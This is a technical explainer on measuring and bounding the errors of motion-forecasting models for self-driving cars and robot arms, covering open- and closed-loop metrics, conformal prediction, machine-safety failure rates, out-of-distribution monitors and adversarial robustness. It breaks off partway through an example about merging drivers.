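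Tests of networks that plan the car's own path show a similar mismatch. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a photorealistic simulator, plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (median distance 1.2 metres) than plans from completed runs (2.0 metres). In one network's plans, 44% of the points required acceleration or turning beyond the simulator's limits. Keeping the endpoint of each plan and smoothing the points before it changed the average distance from the human path by about three centimetres, but raised the driving score on 34 scenes from 23.1 to 39.6. The smoothing did not change the final displacement error (FDE), which depends only on the endpoint.

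*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results across planners. For seven planners, rank by distance error barely matched rank by driving score (a correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect match). For eight planners, an open-loop score that checks the planned path for collisions, lane departures and progress matched much better, at 0.90. Of its components, progress matched driving score best (0.83), while collisions matched much less well (0.45), partly because all eight planners had nearly the same collision result and partly because the closed-loop test penalizes slow driving. The planner with the best safety results came fifth in driving score, so a high driving score is not the same as a low risk of collision.

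Two papers from March 2026 describe forecasting networks trained in closed loop, meaning each network had to continue from the results of its own earlier outputs. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports about the same results as ordinary training when a network forecast six seconds in one go, but collisions fell by 22%, 35% and 17% on three datasets when it updated its forecast as often as possible. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a network trained only on recordings had fewer collisions as the interval between updates shrank to two seconds, but more when it shrank further. Frequent updates correct errors only if the network can handle the situations its own errors create.

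Forecast accuracy and driving improve together when researchers scale up a single design, as Baniodeh and colleagues found at Waymo. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another simulator, where collisions and departures from the road became rarer as the training data grew. For a network that imitated recorded drivers, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. A distance score can therefore help a company compare versions of the same model, but it is a poor basis for choosing between different designs. None of these results links a particular error in metres to a collision rate on real roads.

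### Scores that include the planner

If the harm depends on what the planner does, a score can include a planner. One such score, Planning KL Divergence, came from work on detectors, and the same idea works for forecasts. The software runs a planner once with the true information and once with the model's output, then measures how much the planner's choices differ:

score = Σ p(action) · ln( p(action) / q(action) )

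Here p is the probability the planner gives each action with the true information, and q is the probability with the forecast. In the pedestrian example, suppose the planner would brake with a probability of 95% if it knew the true path, 10% under the forecast that is too slow, and 99% under the forecast that is too fast. The two forecasts then score 2.0 and 0.04, although they have the same ADE. Another score, CAPO, keeps the distance error but gives more weight to the road users who most affect the car's plan.

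The main objection is that the result depends as much on the planner as on the forecast. If the planner in the example kept an extra half metre clear on each side of the car, it would brake under both forecasts, and the two would score almost the same. With a planner that ignored cyclists, a model that forecast cyclists badly would still score well. The reversed rankings in Bouzidi and colleagues' test show that this problem occurs in practice.

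The objection matters most for a public benchmark, or for a supplier whose forecasts will be used in many vehicles. A manufacturer that installs one forecaster with one planner wants to know how that pair behaves, but must repeat the evaluation whenever either one changes. The network for the robot arm in Milan similarly depended on one safety rule.

Tran and colleagues also object that researchers still compute these scores on recordings, where nobody reacts to the car. Closed-loop tests with several planners address both problems but require much more computing. Accurate uncertainty estimates also matter. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), planners succeeded more often with forecasts whose stated confidence matched their real errors, though the robot took somewhat longer routes. A lower ADE did not necessarily improve planning.

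### Rare events in an average

Rare events barely affect a model's average error or the total loss that likelihood training minimizes. Suppose a model makes 10,000 pedestrian forecasts, with an average error of 3 metres for ten people who run into the road and 0.5 metres for everyone else. Those ten raise the overall mean by only 2.5 millimetres. A rival model that fails on the same ten but is 1% more accurate for everyone else would have a mean error about 5 millimetres lower and rank higher. The ten failures would also add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate.

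Benchmark rankings also depend on small differences. Bouzidi and colleagues note that 8 centimetres separate the top 20 entries on Waymo's benchmark. A gap of that size could come entirely from ordinary driving, and it does not show which model would predict a child running into the road.

Scoring difficult scenes separately reveals some of these failures. Bouzidi and colleagues selected scenes in which two road users were expected to reach the point where their paths meet within three seconds of each other. In these scenes, MTR's best-of-six error was 0.94 metres, up from 0.64 on the wider nuPlan data, and Wayformer's was 0.87, up from 0.57. Part of the increase may come from the simulated car moving differently from the recorded one. The selection also includes only conflicts between road users in the recordings, so the results don't show how a model would handle a kind of behaviour that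 nobody recorded.

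## Error bounds that hold at a stated rate

A planner can allow for forecast errors by keeping the robot some distance from a person's predicted position, as Parma and colleagues did with their 0.25-metre buffer. A forecaster's average error is a poor guide to the size of the buffer, because many errors are larger than the average. Conformal prediction instead uses all the past errors to put a region around each new forecast. The region contains the person's true position at a rate the engineer chooses, such as 95% of the time, which is called its coverage.

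### From past errors to a region

Engineers first set aside recordings that they did not use for training, since a model's errors on its own training data tend to be too small. They run the forecaster on each of these held-out cases and score the result, for example by the distance between the forecast and true positions two seconds ahead. Then they sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank p:

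p = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − δ)⌉

Here n is the number of held-out cases, δ is the miss rate the engineers accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. The score at that rank becomes the radius of a circle around every new forecast.

Suppose a pedestrian forecaster made these 19 errors on held-out recordings, in metres:

0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.86, 1.30

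| Coverage wanted | Rank | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 0.62 m |
| 90% | 18 | 0.86 m |
| 95% | 19 | 1.30 m |
| 99% | 20 | No limit |

The mean of these errors is 0.41 metres, and a circle with 90% coverage needs a radius more than twice that. At 99%, the formula sets the radius to the 20th error, which does not exist, so the region becomes the whole plane. A 99% target requires at least 99 held-out cases, and a 99.99% target requires at least 9,999.

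*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof. Nineteen sorted errors leave 20 gaps, including those below the smallest error and above the largest. The next error is equally likely to fall in any of them. Eighteen of the gaps lie below the 18th error, which is 0.86 metres, so the probability that the next error is smaller than that is 18 in 20, or 90%.

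This argument does not depend on how the forecaster works, whether it is a network with millions of weights or the constant-velocity rule. The forecaster's errors need not follow a bell curve, and larger errors only make the circle larger.

### What "on average" leaves out

With y as the true position, ŷ as the forecast and C as the radius, the theorem is

P(|y − ŷ| ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds if the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Cases drawn at random from one set of recordings are exchangeable, but successive moments of one recording are not, because a forecaster that is wrong about someone now will probably still be wrong a tenth of a second later. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for such data by subtracting penalty terms from the coverage. Exchangeability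 also fails when a robot meets people unlike those in the recordings.

Even when the premise holds, the probability is an average over both the held-out data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The coverage engineers actually get from one fixed set of held-out cases, called a calibration set, depends on which cases are in it. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) works out this dependence mathematically. With 19 held-out errors and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. With 1,999 errors, it almost always lies between 88% and 92%, so a large calibration set mostly removes this problem.

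Coverage is an average over new cases, and more data does not change that. Suppose 5% of the people near a school run, and the forecaster is badly wrong about all of them. Its forecast regions could miss every runner and still reach 95% coverage by containing every walker. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can generally guarantee exact coverage for each particular case.

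In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) forecast how far a simulated research car would stray sideways from its planned path when its steering or drive was damaged. They aimed for error bounds that would contain the actual deviation 90% of the time, and measured 90.8% over 4,000 test runs. But coverage was 94.3% on lanes with gentle curves and 84.8% on lanes with sharper curves, where the bounds failed about 1.5 times as often as intended.

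When the team calibrated the two kinds of lane separately, coverage was 90.5% and 90.8%, with wider intervals on the sharper curves. Engineers can do this only for groups they have thought of and recorded often enough. A 99% target for children running out between parked cars would require a separate calibration set with at least 99 recordings of such events.

### Keeping a plan outside the regions

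*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) builds these regions into a robot's planner. At every future step, the robot's planned position must be at least the safety distance plus the radius C from the person's forecast position. With a safety distance of 0.5 metres and a radius of 0.86 metres, the robot stays at least 1.36 metres from the forecast position. If the person is within 0.86 metres of that position, the robot is at least half a metre from the person.

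A plan covers many steps, and each is another chance to miss. If every one of 20 steps had 95% coverage and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 64%. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the accepted failure probability by the number of steps:

δ per step = δ for the whole plan / T

To keep the chance of any miss in a plan of T = 20 steps to at most 5%, each step may miss 0.25% of the time. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, here 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The region at each step is larger than 95% coverage of a single step would require. With the 2,000 held-out cases, its radius is the fifth-largest error instead of the 100th-largest.

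The correction was more cautious than necessary. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test cases stayed inside the regions at all 20 steps, against a target of 475. Adding the chances of failure across steps counts the same failure several times, because a pedestrian who is outside the region at one step is usually outside it at the next.

The robot replans at every step with new forecasts, so it soon replaces the large regions for the distant future with smaller ones. Replanning made its routes more direct than those of a planner that fixed its whole plan at the start. In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs, below the target limit of five.

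Besides exchangeable data, the planner's guarantee requires that the robot's movements do not change how people walk. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously. The guarantee also requires the planner to always find a plan that satisfies the distance condition, which it may not do in a dense crowd.

The junction test relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. Each run lasted 60 planning steps, but the team had only 1,500 held-out cases, so it divided the 5% by 30 steps instead of 60. It also used the smallest radius it had found for each look-ahead time, and let the planner violate the distance condition, with a penalty, if no other plan existed. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the planner that drove the car. The one violation in 100 runs is a test result for that junction and only weakly confirms the proof.

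### Misses per hour

A region with 99% coverage can still miss hundreds of times an hour. A robot that makes ten forecasts a second makes 36,000 an hour, and if 1% of them miss, that is 360 misses. At 99.99% coverage, there are still three or four misses an hour.

Most misses do no harm. The person may be on the other side of the room, or may have moved away from the robot. Misses also come in runs, so 360 of them might belong to a few dozen separate episodes. But safety standards for machines commonly require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If every miss were dangerous, the miss rate at ten forecasts a second would have to be below one in 36 billion to meet that limit. Conformal prediction would then need about 36 billion held-out cases, or a million hours of recordings.

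Research on body movement usually works far below this level. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, used 512 short recordings to calibrate forecasts of people's joint positions at 95%. Each interval covers one coordinate of one joint, so a joint could fall outside the box formed by its three intervals up to 15% of the time. They say the guarantee holds on average and is only empirical when the data depend on time or the situation changes.

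### The failure rates that machine standards allow

ISO 13849-1 is the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It covers safety functions, which are individual protective tasks such as stopping a robot arm when somebody enters its area. The standard grades each safety function by PFH_D, its average hourly rate of dangerous failures, which are those that could leave someone unprotected. The current edition writes PFH without the D, but this changes nothing technically, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance.

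The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, give these ranges:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Less than one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
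| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

No single robot will run for a million hours, which is 114 years of continuous running, but a thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year will together reach that total in three months.

The level a safety function needs depends on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. A paper-cutting machine that a worker loads by hand needs level e, because the worker reaches under the blade all day and has no time to pull back.

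A low failure rate alone is not enough to qualify for a level. Hauke and colleagues stress that the manufacturer also has to guard against software errors and other design faults. The standard sorts control systems into categories by how they behave when a part breaks. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) explains these categories for the previous edition. In Categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the protection, so safety depends on the quality of the components. A Category 2 system tests itself at intervals, but a fault between two tests can still disable the protection.

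Categories 3 and 4 require that no single fault disables the safety function. In practice this means redundancy, usually two separate channels that can each stop the machine. The designer must also guard against causes that could disable both channels at once, such as overheating.

The robot can stop only if its sensor, controller and brake all work, so the designer adds up their failure rates. The total determines the system's safety level, but that level cannot be higher than the weakest part's.

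These rates normally describe hardware failures, while the standard covers software through rules on how engineers write and test it. A learned forecast can be wrong even when all the hardware works and the code has no bugs. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Giving a learned forecast a PFH_D therefore applies the measure to a kind of failure that its usual methods do not cover.

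### A worker's movements at 99.99%

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (April 2026) made the most complete attempt at such a figure. They forecast the movements of a person near a robot arm and aimed for level d, the usual target for robots that work beside people.

Two cameras film the person. A network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is, and the software combines the two views into 3D positions. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to forecast the next ten (0.4 seconds). It also estimates how far off the forecast might be for each joint at each step.

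The conformal score is the distance between the forecast and true positions, divided by the network's estimate of its uncertainty in the most uncertain direction. Engineers calibrate one threshold for each joint and step, 130 in all, at 99.99%. Suppose the threshold is 6 for two joints, and the network estimates an uncertainty of 2 centimetres for an elbow in plain view and 5 centimetres for a hand behind the robot. The regions are then spheres with radii of 12 and 30 centimetres, so the robot keeps farther away from joints the cameras cannot see well.

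Measuring forecast error in real space is important. Thumm and colleagues cite another team's method, which calibrated body forecasts using a network's internal numbers instead. The method aimed for 95% coverage, but its regions contained only 79.3% of the true positions.

The software joins the spheres of neighbouring joints, adds the thickness of the limb between them, and passes the resulting regions to SARA shield, which lets the robot arm move only if it can stop before touching any of them. The forecasts are 40 milliseconds apart, and between forecasts the regions grow at 2 m/s, the ISO 13855 speed for upper limbs.

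For comparison, the team built a worst-case model that starts from the person's last measured pose and lets every joint move at 2 m/s in any direction. The team also tested two variants of its own method. The stricter one uses a single threshold large enough to cover all joints and steps of a forecast at once. The uncalibrated one uses the network's own uncertainty estimates and assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

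| Method | Median region | 95th-percentile region | Joint positions missed | Simulated contacts | PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case model | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0.0005% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, stricter variant | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0.0001% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Learned, calibrated at 99.99% | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 0.016% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 0.68% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

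The calibrated forecast's median region is 7.6 times smaller by volume than the worst-case model's. If the regions were spheres, their radii would be 28 and 55 centimetres, a difference that could determine whether the arm keeps moving in a small work cell. The forecasts were less accurate than the best published ones, with an error of 69 millimetres at 0.4 seconds compared with 57. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to forecasting 13 joints instead of the usual 22.

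Without calibration, the regions were smaller still, but they missed 68 times as many joint positions as intended. The estimated rate of dangerous failures was 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, or one every 62 hours. This is strong evidence that it is unsafe to base a region on a network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

The worst-case model also missed some positions, even though the team had removed all test movements faster than 2 m/s. It starts from a pose produced by the same learned pose estimator, so a joint that the cameras misplace can also lie outside the model's region.

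The stricter variant has a rate 50 times lower than the calibrated forecast's, low enough for level e, and its median region is still 40% smaller than the worst-case model's. When the network's uncertainty is very high, though, the single threshold inflates every sphere, and the 95th-percentile region is about twice as large as the worst-case model's. A planner could use whichever of the two regions is smaller at each moment. The chance of a miss would then be at most the sum of the two regions' separate chances.

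### How the 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ comes about

Thumm and colleagues reason that a contact which the safety check failed to prevent requires a missed forecast, so they multiply three numbers:

PFH_D ≤ checks per hour × P(missed forecast) × P(contact, given a miss)

SARA shield checks the arm's movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The probability of a missed forecast is at most 1.3%. This is far higher than the 0.016% in the table because a forecast counts as missed if even one joint is outside its region at any of the ten steps. The 1.3% is also an upper limit that allows for the amount of test data. Successive test cases share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the team treated them as a much smaller number of independent cases.

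For the third number, the team replayed the missed forecasts in simulation 265 billion times, placing the person at random positions and angles within 10 metres of the robot while the arm followed a recorded pick-and-place movement. Four placements led to contact despite approval by the safety check. Because four is a small count, the team used an upper limit of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ contacts per miss, roughly five times the observed rate.

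900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

The first two numbers alone would allow 11,700 missed forecasts an hour. The third number accounts for nearly all the safety in this calculation, because a miss rarely happens while the worker is in the arm's way. In the simulated workplace, the worker was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour.

If contacts rise in proportion to that time, another seven seconds an hour would raise the figure above 10⁻⁶, outside the range for level d. Someone who hands parts to the robot all day would be in its path far longer. ISO 13849-1 treats exposure as frequent if it happens more than once every 15 minutes or takes up more than a twentieth of the operating time, which is three minutes an hour.

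The failure rates of all the parts add up, so with this result the cameras, computer, controller and brakes would need a combined failure rate below 5 × 10⁻⁸ to keep the total within level d.

### One test subject, one person, one channel

Thumm and colleagues report 99.999% confidence in their bound. This accounts for chance in the test recordings and simulated placements, but not for workers who move differently from the person they tested.

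The recordings come from Human3.6M, a public dataset of people filmed doing everyday activities indoors. The team trained its forecaster on five people, calibrated it on half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested it on a seventh. The calibrated regions missed 0.016% of the seventh person's joint positions, against a target of 0.01%. This gap is unsurprising because calibration and testing each used only one person, and a new person's movements are not exchangeable with those of the person used for calibration. If another worker's movements doubled the number of missed forecasts, PFH_D would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c.

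Removing movements faster than 2 m/s probably improved the results of all the methods, but a worker who snatches a hand back or grabs at a falling part can exceed that speed. The method also assumes that one person is present throughout. Thumm and colleagues defer the case of people entering or leaving the workspace to future work, though this happens all the time in factories.

The system is a single channel, with one set of cameras, one computer and no backup. The team says it cannot meet a category such as 3, and that a PFH_D below 10⁻⁶ is "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. Computing time is another obstacle. On a powerful desktop computer, the median forecast took 66 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between camera images, and the team has not yet guaranteed an upper limit.

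More than two thirds of that time goes to a filter for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning camera images or movements unlike those the networks were trained on. The filter scores each input by how unfamiliar it is to the network, and its cut-off rejects about 10% of ordinary inputs.

The software replaces each rejected pose with the one it had forecast for that moment, because a forecast needs 50 valid poses in a row. If it discarded rejected poses instead, and the filter rejected 5% at random, 92% of forecasts would be impossible. The software accepts a new forecast only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it continues with the old forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

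Compared with requiring all 50 poses to be real, reusing forecasts for some of them cut the number of moments with too few valid poses by 24% and raised the average forecast error by only 1.9%. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage guarantee does not apply to reused forecasts.

The filter caught two of the 436 missed forecasts and accepted the inputs behind the rest as ordinary. The safety figure, PFH_D, was practically the same with and without it. In a separate check, the filter distinguished images of people from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but that is much easier than spotting a worker who moves in an unusual way.

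The team also ran the system on a real robot arm with a single depth camera. In every trial, the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of trials. Even thousands of trials would not have been enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a million hours.

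## Unfamiliar situations and the robot's own influence

Applying the error bounds in the previous section to a working robot assumes that the situations it meets resemble the held-out recordings. If they do, and the forecaster's error exceeded a certain radius in, say, 5% of recorded cases, the forecaster's error in use will exceed that radius in about 5% of cases.

The first premise is a measurement, and more recordings make it more precise. The second is an assumption that the held-out recordings cannot test, because they usually come from the same places and people as the training data. This assumption can fail if the robot meets something the recordings do not contain, or if the robot changes how people around it behave by acting on its forecasts.

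### Scoring an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) sorts earlier detectors for motion forecasts into three families. Some run several forecasters on the same input and treat disagreement as a warning. Others train a network to compress a track and rebuild it, on the assumption that it will rebuild unusual tracks badly. The rest compare the forecaster's internal numbers for an input with those it produced for the training data.

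De Vita and colleagues score how unfamiliar an input is by testing the network on the past, because the error of its actual forecast is unknown until the future has happened. They split the track that the car has already observed into two halves and train an extra output stage to forecast the second half from the first. Because the true second half is known, the software can compute how much the numbers entering the last layer would have to change to fit it. If they would have to change a lot, the input is probably unfamiliar. The original forecaster is not changed, so it remains as accurate as before.

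The test recordings included two cities missing from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and weather such as rain and snow. The usual measure for a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The new method reached 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier one. The plain error on the second half of the track reached only 51%, perhaps because ordinary driving at a busy junction is also hard to forecast.

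In a second test, the team removed one kind of movement at a time from the training data and checked whether the detector flagged it. The detector scored about 70% for left turns, 71% for right turns and 79% for fast driving. These are clear improvements, but a detector that ranks three in ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order will miss many unfamiliar inputs unless it also raises many false alarms.

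The labels in the first test also give only the location and weather of each recording. A car in an unfamiliar city such as Tel Aviv may be easy to forecast if it follows its lane, while a car in a familiar city may do something strange. The 71% figure therefore does not measure the share of wrong forecasts the detector would catch.

### Familiar scenes and unusual behaviour

A detector of this kind works from the past track and the scene, so two pedestrians who have walked the same way along the same pavement for five seconds get the same score, even if one of them then runs into the road. No improvement to the score can separate them, because they differ only in what they do next. The filter that Thumm and colleagues used removed only 2 of 436 missed forecasts. The towed pickup in Phoenix, by contrast, looked odd throughout the tow, so a detector would have had something unusual to detect.

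A system can also monitor the forecasts instead of the inputs. Guo and Su (2025) argue for this in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* because planners act on forecasts, and a check of the scene alone can miss a wrong forecast. Their later paper, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), describes such failures as often silent, because the forecast paths still look plausible and the model's uncertainty estimate does not rise.

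Their monitor compares each forecast with what the road user then did. Errors vary a great deal even when nothing is wrong. On three sets of driving recordings, they switched between a low and a high level, rarely on motorways and at most time steps in places full of pedestrians. A monitor that expected steady errors would raise an alarm at every busy junction. This one learns the normal pattern of switching from the training data and measures how far each block of recent errors departs from it. It then keeps a running total:

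new total = max(0, old total + departure − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.3 and the alarm threshold is 1.2. Departures of 0.1 in ordinary driving keep the total at zero. If snow starts and the departure rises to 0.8, the total reaches 0.5, 1.0 and then 1.5, so the alarm comes after the third block. Adding up departures across blocks lets the monitor detect a change too small to stand out in any single block.

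The monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on motorway recordings, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in the most disorderly traffic, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the best earlier method. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the real changes, the monitor also raised false alarms in 24%, 31% and 39% of ordinary cases, respectively. If one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, about 250 of every 251 alarms at the motorway rate would be false.

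The alarm also comes late, because the monitor must wait three seconds to measure the full error of a three-second forecast, and it needs several such errors before it raises the alarm. It can therefore help with lasting conditions such as snow, but not with a one-time event such as a child running into the road.

### After an alarm

When an alarm sounds, the robot should act without relying on the doubtful forecast. A robot arm can stop, or use a worst-case bound until the alarm ends. Thumm and colleagues' software briefly reuses its last accepted forecast. They reason that an old forecast probably resembles the calibration data more than a strange new input does. The software also treats an image with no person in it as an alarm.

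A car has fewer options because of the traffic behind it, but it can slow down gently, which shortens its stopping distance whatever the people nearby do. The car in the earlier examples needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 from 30 km/h. Slowing to 30 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres, so the alarm is useful only if it sounds well before the danger.

False alarms limit how strong the response can be. A car that braked hard in a quarter of ordinary situations would itself be a hazard, and its owner would soon raise the threshold or switch the detector off. Slowing slightly or widening the region around a pedestrian is less disruptive, so the robot can do it more often. But a small response gives less protection in the few cases where the alarm is right.

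### Bounds that adjust during operation

Instead of raising an alarm, the software can resize its error bounds as it goes. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use a rule that another team had developed for data that change over time. The engineers choose a target miss rate δ, such as 10%. The software keeps its own working rate δ_t, uses it to look up the radius among recent errors, and updates it after each observation:

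δ_t+1 = δ_t + γ · (δ − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last region missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly the rule reacts. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5 points, so nine hits offset one miss.

This example uses the 19 pedestrian errors from the previous section and, for simplicity, keeps the list unchanged. At a working rate of 10%, the radius is 0.86 metres. One miss lowers the rate to 5.5% and increases the radius to 1.30 metres. A second miss lowers the rate to 1%, and 19 errors are too few to set a radius at that rate, so the region has no limit. In practice, Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the farthest the obstacle could physically move in one step, which is a worst-case bound.

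The rule needs no assumption that the future resembles the past. Whatever people do, the average coverage over T updates satisfies

average coverage ≥ 1 − δ − (δ_0 + γ)/(T·γ)

where δ_0 is the working rate at the start. With the numbers above and a start at 10%, the last term is 3/T. After 30 updates, the theorem promises at least 80% coverage on average, and after 3,000 updates at least 89.9%. At 20 updates a second, these take a second and a half and two and a half minutes.

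This guarantee applies only to the average over time and does not protect against a miss in the next second. The rule widens the region after a miss, so the first sudden movement falls outside it, as it would with a fixed region. Long runs of hits also shrink the region, so a mobile robot that has spent ten minutes in a quiet corridor may enter a busy crossing with a region that is too small.

The theorem also covers only forecasts one step ahead, which in the team's drone simulation was a twentieth of a second. A miss in a forecast two seconds ahead can be detected only after those two seconds have passed. Dixit and colleagues use the same rule for these longer forecasts but prove nothing about them.

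Finally, the safety result assumes that the planner can always find a path that respects the current regions. In simulations of a frisbee thrown at a drone, with 1,000 throws per target, the planner found such paths throughout 84% of runs with a 2.5% target and 81% with a 5% target. In those runs, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time and kept a smaller distance from it than two other methods did. The planner failed in the other runs because the regions grew suddenly when γ was too large. A small γ would avoid this, but the regions would then take longer to widen when something changes.

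### Small changes to the input

An input very close to the training data can also produce a bad forecast. Researchers test for this by searching for small changes to a recorded track that make the forecast as wrong as possible. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on vehicles at German roundabouts and in a driving simulator. The tests allowed only changes that a real vehicle could make.

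Changes of at most 25 centimetres raised one established network's average error at the roundabouts from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. The same changes raised the error of a second, initially less accurate network only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. Testing on ordinary recordings alone would not have shown that the more accurate network was far more fragile.

The team's defence, randomized smoothing, makes 20 copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and averages the forecasts. This tends to remove errors that depend on one precise pattern in the input. The table shows the average error at the roundabouts for the more fragile network, with the smallest of the three noise settings.

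| Version | Unaltered tracks | Tracks changed by up to 25 cm |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.12 m | 4.99 m |
| Noise on positions, same network | 0.34 m | 1.41 m |
| Noise on acceleration and steering, network retrained with noise | 0.38 m | 0.49 m |

Smoothing removed most of the damage but roughly tripled the error on unaltered tracks. According to the paper's abstract, the defence does not compromise accuracy in ordinary use, which is true in the other tests but not for this network at the roundabouts. The best kind of noise also depended on the network. When noise was added to acceleration and steering without retraining, the highest level made the fragile network perform worse than it did with no defence, while a low level improved the sturdier network on both altered and unaltered tracks.

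Sensor errors are mostly random and rarely match the most harmful pattern, so these tests are a poor guide to how often a forecast will fail on the road. They do show that a forecaster can fail on an input only 25 centimetres from one it handles well.

### A driver who yields only to a push

The second premise can also fail in a familiar place among familiar people, because the robot's own behaviour is part of the situation. Suppose a self-driving car on a slip road is about to join a motorway at 20 m/s. Driver B is in the lane it would enter, 20 metres behind the point of entry and travelling at 25 m/s. B will slow down only if the car starts to move into the lane.

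If B did nothing, it would hit the car four seconds after the merge. If B brakes gently at 1.5 m/s² after a one-second delay, the gap shrinks by 13 metres and B ends up about 7 metres behind the car. So the merge is possible, though tight.

As in the earlier merge, a fixed forecast that B will keep its speed makes the planner wait. B then drives past at 25 m/s, as forecast. The same happens at the next merge and the one after. The forecast is right each time, but the car never collects data showing that it could have merged.

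An action-dependent forecast instead makes a separate prediction for each action the car might take. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trained a network to do this by sometimes adding another road user's future path to its inputs. It also measures how much one driver influences another by comparing the forecasts for the second driver with and without the first driver's path as an input, using the same sum of p · ln(p/q) used earlier to compare a planner's choices. If the forecast gives B a 90% chance of slowing when the car pushes in, and a 10% chance when the car's plan is unknown, the score is 1.76, whereas it would be zero if B ignored the car.

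According to *INTERACT* (2026), most forecasting models still don't account for what the robot intends to do. The paper makes an existing joint network's forecasts depend on the car's plan, without retraining, by fixing the car's movements to that plan and letting the network forecast everyone else's. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does something similar with simulated drivers. In its demonstration, one car brakes for five seconds instead of following its original path, and the forecasts for the other cars hardly change, since the model treats them as unaffected by that car. Nobody can check these forecasts against the recording, because the car did not brake in it.

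### What recordings leave open

An action-dependent forecast needs evidence about what follows each action to be reliable. If a company's earlier software always waited on the slip road, its recordings contain no case of the car pushing in, so the network extrapolates its forecast for that action from other situations.

Recordings of human drivers contain such cases, but people choose when to push in. Imagine 1,000 merges like the one above. In 300 of them, B has already decided to let the other driver in and flashes the headlights, so the merging driver goes. In the other 700, B has made no such decision, and the merging drivers push in only ten times. B brakes in five of those ten.

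| | Merging driver pushes in | B slows down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B flashed the headlights | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| B gave no signal | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All recorded cases | 310 | 305 | 98% |

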